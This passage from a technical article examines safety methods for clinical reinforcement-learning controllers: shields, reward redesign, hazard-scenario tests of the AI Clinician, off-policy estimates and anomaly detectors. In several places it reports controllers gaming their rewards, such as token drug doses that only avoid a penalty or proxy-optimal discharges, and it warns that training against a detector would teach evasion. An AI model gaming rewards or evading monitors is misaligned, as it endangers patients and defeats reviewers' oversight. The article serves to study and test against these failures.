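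This is a very good result by the usual clinical target of at least 70% of time in range. But the theorem rules out any time above 180, so the result also shows how little a proof guarantees outside its own model. With insulin, glucose that is too high is less dangerous than glucose that is too low. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017), which also applies formal methods to an artificial pancreas, treats some temporary high glucose after meals as acceptable but hypoglycaemia as something to avoid as far as possible.

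### Changing the reward to rule out an action

A shield needs access to the controller's actions. Someone who can influence only the reward might instead change it so that no good policy uses a forbidden action. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, look for the smallest such change.

The designer lists the permitted actions in each state, and a policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. Prasad and colleagues instead apply the term to rewards, and whether a reward is admissible depends on past practice and on how well the records support an evaluation. An admissible reward could therefore lead to a forbidden action if clinicians had often taken that action.

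Let $\bar R$ be the original reward, $R$ the new one, and $\rho(\pi, \bar R)$ the discounted score of policy $\pi$ under the original reward, scaled to an average per step. The problem is

$$\min_R\ \max_\pi\ \lVert \bar R - R\rVert_2 - \lambda\,\rho(\pi,\bar R)$$

where every policy within $\epsilon$ of the best score under $R$ must be admissible, and $\pi$ is the one among them that does worst under the original reward. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much performance matters compared with the size of the change. The margin $\epsilon$ allows for training that finds a good policy but not the best one.

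Banihashem and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always keep the cost within a factor of about $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ of the minimum, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states and four actions, that factor is about 20. The problem is hard because the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

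The surrogate problem is to choose one admissible policy and change the reward until every near-optimal policy acts like the chosen policy in the states that policy visits. A solution satisfies the original safety requirement, and its objective value exceeds the minimum by at most $\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time any policy spends in a state it visits. The surrogate is also NP-hard in general, but it has an exact solution when actions do not affect which state comes next.

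A two-state example illustrates that solution. A patient's glucose is high half the time and low half the time, and the controller can dose or wait. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the choice does not affect the next state, although real insulin does. Dosing is forbidden when glucose is low, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5:

| State and action | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| High, dose | 5 | 5 |
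| High, wait | 2 | 2 |
| Low, dose (forbidden) | 4 | 2 |
| Low, wait | 1 | 3 |

In the low state, the permitted action must beat the forbidden dose by $\epsilon$ divided by the share of time spent there, which is $0.5/0.5 = 1$. Raising the permitted action's reward by 2 and lowering the forbidden dose's reward by 2 achieves this, and moves the reward function a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$. Lowering only the forbidden dose's reward would require cutting it from 4 to 0, a distance of 4.

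If the low state occurred only 0.1% of the time, the gap would have to be 0.5/0.001 = 500, and the new rewards would be about −248 for dosing and +253 for waiting. A policy that makes a mistake only in a rare state loses little on average, so it still counts as near-optimal unless the gap is very large. Penalties have the same weakness. The guarantee also no longer holds if training falls short of the best score by more than $\epsilon$.

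For larger problems, Banihashem and colleagues start with the best admissible policy and search for others that require less change to the reward. The search reduced the objective from 14.96 to 3.82 in one of three small grid worlds and from 9.46 to 7.92 in another. In the third, where the controller had to avoid the edge of a cliff, it found no improvement. Another method they tried on the cliff produced a policy that avoided the edge but never reached the goal, because it moved back and forth between the starting cell and the one below it.

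Banihashem and colleagues' algorithm works only when a table can list every state, so it cannot handle most patient data. For a designer who controls the software, removing a forbidden action from the controller's options is easier than changing the reward. Changing the reward makes more sense when someone else trains the controller.

### Why logic does not translate easily into reward

A designer might convert a rule written in temporal logic into a reward and then use ordinary training. The usual approach is to build an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying the rule, and to give a reward whenever it records progress. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how an earlier version of this approach can favour the wrong policy.

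In one example, a controller moves on a grid of four cells. It starts in one corner and must eventually stay in either of the two neighbouring cells, A or B, without ever entering the opposite corner. At each step it can stay put or move, but if it moves, chance decides which of the two adjacent cells it enters. It can always satisfy the rule by moving once and staying wherever it lands.

The earlier method builds a separate reward for each way of satisfying the rule, so one reward pays for staying in A and the other for staying in B. If the controller lands in B under the reward for A, it leaves to try again. With equal chances, half of those moves end in the forbidden corner and half return to the start. The chance of ever reaching A is therefore

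$$V = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,V$$

which gives $V = 2/3$. The best policy for this reward breaks the rule a third of the time, although another policy never breaks it. The reward for B has the same fault.

Hahn and colleagues (2018) also consider rules that require the controller to keep returning to a goal. Suppose one policy returns every ten steps without fail, and another returns at every step but has a 50% chance of failing completely. A reward of 1 per return favors the riskier policy, which averages 0.5 per step, over the reliable one, which averages 0.1.

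One repair is to give each recorded success a small chance, $1-\zeta$, of ending the run with a reward of 1, the only reward available. The reliable policy is then certain to earn the reward eventually, while the gamble earns it only half the time. But a policy that makes progress at first and later gets stuck may collect the reward before it gets stuck, so $\zeta$ must be close to 1.

In a test with 41 states, the estimated success rate of such a policy fell to its true value of zero only at $\zeta = 0.9999$. Each run lasted 80 steps, so even a policy that succeeded at every step would have earned a reward in only 0.8% of runs. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that rewards arrive very late and training needs long runs, and they propose a form of discounting to make rewards arrive sooner.

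*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves more general limits. If the decision process stays the same, some temporal logic rules have no equivalent discounted reward that works for all transition probabilities, even when the reward can depend on the past. For safety rules, no conversion to discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the rule, even if the conversion modifies the process. No learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every safety rule after a number of mistakes set in advance.

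A safety rule that must always hold is sensitive to tiny risks. If a controller repeats one action forever, the probability of never breaking the rule is 1 if the action has no risk, but 0 if it has a one-in-a-million risk at each step. Yet a million trials of the risky action have a 37% chance of showing no failure, and a discounted reward would hardly distinguish the two actions. A rule with a time limit avoids this jump from 1 to 0. Over one day of five-minute steps, the risky action has about a 0.03% chance of breaking the rule, and a clinician can judge whether that is acceptable.

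### Wrong rules and states with no safe action

A mistake in a hard rule can do more damage than a mistake in a penalty, because no benefit can outweigh the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest rules for an autonomous car such as always driving in the correct lane. A car that followed this rule literally could not cross the line to avoid a pedestrian, however large the penalty for hitting someone.

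Rules can also work badly together. Kwon and colleagues compared their shield with one that used fixed thresholds for glucose and active insulin, and the fixed-threshold shield often did worse than no shield. Large corrections for high glucose led to lows, the lows triggered meals, and the meals raised glucose again.

A correct rule does not fix other errors in the reward. A controller rewarded for cheap treatment can save money by giving too little insulin, and a shield against low glucose would never block this. A rule against high glucose would help, but after a large meal the controller may be unable to satisfy it without risking low glucose later. The designer then has to rank the rules, and for insulin the rule against low glucose would normally come first.

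Sometimes no permitted action is safe, as with the patient at 100 who still has a unit of insulin working. A shield with an accurate model would have prevented this, but a sensor error or unexpected exercise can still cause it. The designer must therefore choose a fallback in advance, such as an alarm or the 15 grams of carbohydrate in Kwon and colleagues' emergency rule. An insulin pump cannot deliver carbohydrate, so the emergency rule works only if the patient is awake and able to eat, or someone else is there to help.

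## Testing the trained policy before it is used

Constraints and shields stop only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Before a policy advises on real patients, a reviewer should look for other dangers, starting with tests that need only the policy and old records.

### Retraining with slightly different rewards

Clinicians can usually say which reward weights would be unreasonable, even though they can rarely name one correct set. A reviewer can therefore train policies with several sets of weights from across the reasonable range and count how many recommendations change for the same recorded patients. Zhao regards large changes as evidence of a specification problem and recommends varying the time horizon as well as the weights.

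Training also involves chance, so some recommendations will change even when the reward stays the same. Suppose two policies trained on the same reward recommend different treatments in 8% of 1,000 recorded patient-hours. If two policies trained with weights from opposite ends of the range differ in 10% of those hours, the exact weights hardly matter. If they differ in 35%, the treatment in about a quarter of the hours depends on a choice of weights that clinicians could not settle. The reviewer should also check the size of each change, because moving up one dose is less serious than moving from no drug to the maximum.

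In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) compared sepsis treatment policies trained with different reward functions. They used the first 72 hours of intensive-care records from 7,956 patients, and the policies chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The baseline reward gave credit for each hour's fall in the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. The alternatives combined survival time with the organ-failure score at the end of the stay, in various proportions.

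Every alternative led to high doses of fluid more often than the baseline did, and one recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. The policies also varied considerably with the proportions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* similarly found that rewards based on outcomes led to more aggressive treatment than a reward learned from clinical narratives.

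Lu and colleagues compared how often each policy recommended each dose, which can miss changes for individual patients. If one policy gives a drug only to patients with low blood pressure and another gives it only to an equal number with normal blood pressure, the dose frequencies are identical, but the recommendations differ for every patient in both groups. The comparison also mixed the effect of the reward with that of policy selection. For each setting, the researchers trained five policies and kept one, which they chose by an off-policy estimate for the baseline reward but by the learning algorithm's value estimate for the alternatives.

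Changes unrelated to the reward also had large effects. Dividing the records into four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often. Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state made it recommend vasopressors at every step. A reviewer testing the reward should therefore hold these choices fixed, then vary them separately.

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, provide a comparison in terms of deaths. Using records from 14,012 sepsis patients, they built seven rewards from three pairs of measurements, learned the weights from the data, and estimated mortality under each resulting policy:

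| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Two organ-failure scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' practice | 14.5% |

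Yu and Huang emphasise that the best policy's estimated mortality is 3.2 percentage points below the clinicians'. But the estimates for the seven rewards differ by up to 5.9 points, and all seven rewards use measurements that a sepsis specialist might reasonably propose. The reported margins of error, about half a point either way, do not include uncertainty from the choice of reward. The reward with blood pressure and lactate had the worst estimate. Adding blood oxygen and clotting time to it gave the best, even though those two measurements alone did no better than the clinicians. This could mean that the combination captures something important, as the researchers believe, or that the estimates are unstable.

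If the policies differ widely, some of their recommendations may still be usable. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which policies trained under many reasonable settings recommend the same treatment, then having specialists assess those recommendations. These shared recommendations can still be wrong, because rewards that all leave out the same outcome can lead to the same mistake.

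### Hazard scenarios

A reviewer can also test a policy in situations where clinicians already know that certain actions are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* for the AI Clinician, the sepsis controller whose original reward depended only on survival. Several of them had helped develop the controller.

A study of a controller that advises on sepsis treatment used a safety-engineering method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Developers start from the hazards of the whole system, here the treatment of a patient with the controller's advice, and derive safety requirements for the part that learns. They then test the model against those requirements, adjust it and test again.

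The researchers defined scenarios of under- and overdosing for both fluids and vasopressors. They counted how often clinicians had taken the hazardous action in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records:

| Situation | Hazardous action | Decision points in this situation | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure (below 55) | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
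| B. High blood pressure (above 95) | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Low blood pressure (55 or below) and low venous pressure (5 or below) | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D. Normal blood pressure (75 or above), high venous pressure (15 or above) and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

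To compare the AI Clinician with clinicians, Festor and colleagues used a z-test for the difference between two proportions:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_{\text{AI}} - \hat p_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{2\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases at risk, and $\hat p$ is the average of the two hazard rates. If the true rates are equal, $z$ falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time. Because clinicians disagree on the cut-offs for low and high blood pressure, the researchers repeated the test over a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician had a significantly lower hazard rate in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not significant.

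The result for scenario C may reflect its small number of decision points. Scenario A has 29,089, so a difference of about 0.8 percentage points is enough for significance, while scenario C has 661 and needs a difference of about 5.4 points.

The formula also treats all decision points as independent, but a patient whose blood pressure stays low for a day contributes many similar ones. If each patient contributed 20 decision points with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 0.8-point threshold for scenario A would rise to about 2.6. The test also does not account for the clinician and the controller having faced the same cases, but this omission usually makes it too cautious.

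### Retraining the AI Clinician with penalties

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a clinician's decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios. They found the figure by trial and error, as the penalty that was just large enough to alter the policy. The table gives the total number of hazardous decisions over all four scenarios:

| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Change from clinicians |
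|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −7% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −12% |

Retraining removed only 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, about 6%, though the researchers describe the retrained model as safer. Most of the hazardous recommendations probably come from Scenario A, since it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' hazardous decisions.

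The size of the penalty may explain why so many hazards remain. Riachi and colleagues report that the AI Clinician's reward gives 100 points for survival. If death scores −100, a penalty of 30 cancels out a 15-percentage-point gain in survival, so the trained policy can still choose a hazardous action that appears to improve survival by more than that. In scenario A, clinicians more often withheld treatment from less ill patients, many of whom would have survived anyway. This can make withholding treatment look beneficial in the records.

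The way the controller represents patients could be another cause. The AI Clinician sorts patients into a fixed set of states, so patients with different blood pressures can share a state and receive the same recommendation. A filter that checks each patient's actual blood pressure would block every recommendation that matches a scenario, however the reward and states are defined.

A policy could also exploit the way the scenarios define a hazard. In scenario A, any dose of vasopressor, however small, removes the penalty. The retrained policy recommended more low doses of vasopressors, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to correct untreated low blood pressure. That may be right, but a policy that had only learned to avoid the penalty would do the same. A reviewer could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the recommended doses are large enough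 to raise blood pressure.

The researchers measured the reported improvement on the same scenarios and records they used for retraining. A fairer test would hold back some scenarios and patients from retraining. Festor and colleagues name several hazards they did not include, such as giving large amounts of fluid to a patient with heart failure, and these would make good held-back tests.

### Who decides what counts as a hazard

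Expert clinicians defined the four scenarios over several rounds, drawing on published research and the data recorded in the database. Festor and colleagues accept that the selection may seem arbitrary. They acknowledge that experts do not agree on how best to treat sepsis, but argue that some decisions, including the ones they chose, are obviously dangerous.

This is hard to accept for scenario A, because clinicians took the supposedly dangerous action more than half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions and found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had a low organ-failure score, low lactate and no sedation. They suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, many of these decisions were reasonable, and a controller that gave more treatment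 could do harm while scoring better on the safety test.

The other scenarios have exceptions too. Some patients with brain injuries need unusually high blood pressure. Central venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid needs, but it was the closest one in the data. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but think some end-of-life patients remained. They did not assess whether patients fared worse after decisions that matched a scenario, because it is hard to estimate outcomes under a different policy.

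A hospital could strengthen such a test by asking clinicians who did not develop the controller to judge a sample of the flagged cases. The clinicians should not know whether a person or the controller made each decision. Cases on which the clinicians disagree should not count as clear hazards.

A policy can pass a short list of scenarios and still be dangerous in situations the list doesn't cover. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, policies gave vasopressors to patients with mild organ failure five to seven times as often as physicians did, but rarely gave the most severely ill patients the maximum doses that physicians commonly gave them. None of the four scenarios covers a mildly ill patient with normal blood pressure who receives an unnecessary vasopressor. Reviewers should therefore also compare the policy's decisions with those of clinicians separately for mild, moderate and severe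 illness.

### When a high estimate depends on a few patients

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's value from the records. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the clinicians 0.

A reviewer can check whether such numbers are plausible by converting them into survival rates. If survival is worth 100 points and death is worth less than zero, a value of 99.5 means that at least 99.5% of patients survive. In the sepsis records that Yu and Huang took from the same database, 14.5% of patients died. Better dosing of two drugs is very unlikely to prevent almost all of those deaths. The clinicians' score of 0 is also odd, because if death is worth −100, it means that half the patients died.

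An estimate this high can arise when a few survivors carry nearly all the weight. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant of the reweighting described earlier, divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. Suppose 1,000 patients have these made-up weights under a new policy:

| Patients | Combined weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Survived |
| 1 | 200 | Survived |
| 1 | 100 | Survived |
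| 30 | 4.5 | Survived |
| 10 | 1.5 | Died |
| 957 | 0 | Mixed |

With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, the estimate is

$$\frac{100\,(604.5 - 1.5)}{606} = 99.5$$

The effective sample size is only 2.6. If the patient with the largest weight had died, the estimate would have been 0.5. A quarter of the 40 patients with small weights died, but those 40 patients have almost no influence on the estimate.

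Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem. Festor and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original patients, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate each time. In the made-up example, about 95% of such samples contain at least one of the three dominant survivors, and almost all of those samples give estimates close to 100. The interval looks narrow because no dominant patient in the data happened to die. For the original AI Clinician, the middle half of the 2,000 estimates all rounded to 99.5. This is a reason to ask for the effective sample size and inspect the patients with the largest weights, though it does not prove that a few patients determined the result.

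More stable estimators can introduce other errors. Yu and Huang propose one that varied less than the alternatives in their tests. But by their analysis, its bias can in principle be as large as the number of steps multiplied by the largest reward per step, which is the most any policy could earn in total.

Zhao recommends reporting at least two types of estimator, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions that the records do not reliably cover. If the estimates disagree, researchers should report the disagreement rather than only the estimate most favourable to their policy. Agreement is useful but limited evidence, because all the estimators rely on the same record of the patient's state.

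Even good estimates of a policy's value may not identify one best policy. When Lu and colleagues trained their sepsis policy repeatedly with the same reward, the resulting policies had similar estimated values but quite different patterns of vasopressor use, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing among them.

### Why the proxy reward cannot reveal its own faults

Suppose a hospital had unlimited records and a perfect estimator. If it used the proxy reward to calculate value, the evaluation would still miss a misspecification. The best policy for the proxy satisfies

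$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \ge V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

whether the proxy is right or wrong. The better the training, the higher this value becomes, even if the policy earned it by exploiting a flaw.

In the earlier discharge example, the reward did not count deaths at home, so discharging the patient today scored 0 and keeping them in hospital for five more days scored −5. Even a perfect estimate of these scores would rank discharging today higher, although it raises the risk of death from 1% to 15%.

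To find the fault, a reviewer has to measure outcomes that the reward leaves out. The importance weights depend on the recorded actions, not the reward, so the same weights can be used to estimate deaths at home, readmissions, side effects and any other recorded outcome. Listing these estimates separately also lets clinicians see which outcomes the policy makes worse while improving others, which a single value would hide. The estimates still have the usual weaknesses, and outcomes that nobody recorded can't be estimated this way.

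The values for the AI Clinician are hard to compare for a related reason. Festor and colleagues point out that an off-policy estimate depends directly on the reward, and they scored the retrained model with the new penalties but the original model without them. The fall from 99.5 to 90 could come from penalties the retrained model still incurs, from lower estimated survival, or from both. Scoring both models under both rewards would separate these effects. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge the claim that the added safety had little effect on performance.

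Evaluating every policy on survival alone would avoid some of these problems. Riachi and colleagues consider rewards based only on survival simpler and less prone to misspecification, but warn that they increase the variance of off-policy estimates. A reviewer may therefore have to choose between a precise estimate of an intermediate measure, such as the organ-failure score, and an imprecise estimate of survival, the outcome that matters.

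### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

If nobody can measure the true reward, a reviewer can check whether a new policy behaves very differently from one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues tested this on their highway and COVID simulators. For each task they trained policies of various sizes, and one of the researchers labelled each one acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. They left out ambiguous cases. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding performance.

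Their detectors calculate the distance between the two policies' action probabilities at each step of a simulated run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The score for the run is either the average or the range of these distances, and a larger score makes a policy more suspicious.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

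| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed in place of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
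| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the merge task with average speed as the proxy, where strong controllers stopped cars on the ramp, two of the three detectors did little better than guessing. The range-based detector did best on that task and on the COVID task, perhaps because an average can hide a brief but important difference. If two policies act identically for 199 steps and completely differently for one, the average Hellinger distance between them is 0.005, but the range is 1.

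These figures are also very uncertain. The first task has only 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the figure by nearly 5 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task. Flagging all ten policies would have achieved the same score, because 70% of the flags would be correct and no problematic policy would escape:

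$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.824$$

Distance from a trusted policy does not show whether the new policy is better or worse. If the trusted policy performs only moderately well, a much better controller would also look anomalous, so a high anomaly score should prompt a closer look at what the policy does, not an automatic rejection. Pan and colleagues warn that adding the detector to the training objective would push the policy to evade it, so the detector would have to be adversarially robust.

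In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues later built a discriminator that also compares the states that two policies reach, so it might catch differences that these detectors miss. But they built it to limit a policy during training, so a reviewer would first have to test how well it sorts finished policies.

A hospital without a simulator can still compare the policy's recommendations with clinicians' decisions in recorded states. Zhao regards the difference between a policy and past practice as a measure of how much of the proposed treatment is untested. The comparison cannot cover the states that patients would reach after several days under the new policy.

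### From records to patients

When Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician, they knew of no high-performance sepsis simulator they could use to explore the policy's safety limits. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a simulated sepsis environment built from MIMIC-III records, in which patients vary in how they respond to treatment. Reviewers could use it to observe a policy over many steps. But its reward comes from an organ-failure score, so a policy that does well in it has not necessarily reduced deaths. Like any simulator fitted to records, it also has little information about treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

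Zhao sets out the stages that should follow as the risks permit:

1. Replay on old records, and simulation.
2. Validation on data from other hospitals and later years.
3. Silent deployment, in which the policy receives live data but clinicians do not see its recommendations.
4. Limited use as advice, with clinicians free to override it.
5. A controlled prospective study, such as a randomised trial.

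Validation should cover different time periods as well as different hospitals, because staffing, treatment protocols and recording systems change over time. Randomly splitting one hospital's records into training and test sets hides these differences.

Silent deployment can reveal timing problems that are hidden in old records. Suppose a clinician gives a drug at 2:15 and a nurse measures blood pressure at 2:45. If researchers group the data by hour, the policy may appear to choose the drug based on a measurement that the drug had already affected. Lu and colleagues corrected for this by moving such measurements into the next time step, and they note that reinforcement learning studies rarely do so. With live data, the policy cannot use a measurement that has not yet been taken. Reviewers can also count how often the silent policy matches a hazard scenario, but they cannot learn how patients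 would have fared if clinicians had followed its recommendations.

Once clinicians see the recommendations, the treatment depends on how they respond. They may follow good and bad advice alike, or ignore frequent alerts. Zhao therefore recommends recording overrides and response times, and evaluating the clinician and the policy together. A policy with good results in silent deployment could still make care worse if its alerts distract staff.

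A randomised trial can show whether patients benefit, but it has to be large. Researchers would need about 1,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the policy cut mortality from 14.5% to 11.3%, the improvement Yu and Huang estimated. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If the policy fatally mistreats one patient in 1,000, a group of 1,700 has an 18% chance of containing no such case. If one or two occur, they will be hard to distinguish from the roughly 200 other deaths.

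Few clinical systems appear to have reached that stage. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed 21 studies published from 2010 to 2019 and called for validation in real clinical settings. Zhao (2026), reviewing research through 2025, still finds that researchers developed and tested most policies on past records. Intensive-care studies commonly use only one or two databases. Studies of mobile health apps more often randomise their participants, but they tend to measure short-term changes in behaviour rather than lasting effects on health.

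The review does not count how many systems have reached each stage. It proposes that every study state the highest stage it has reached, and that future reviews record this for each system. It also cites a 2014 study that tested reinforcement learning for anaesthesia in human volunteers, so direct tests on people exist outside mobile health.

Testing has to continue after a successful trial, because a policy that changes treatment also changes which patients it is later used on. If a ventilator controller weans patients earlier, for example, the patients still on ventilators will be sicker on average than those in its training records. Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes for different groups of patients, the mix of recommended actions and the rate of overrides. The hospital should decide before launch how large a change in these measures would lead it to review or withdraw the policy.
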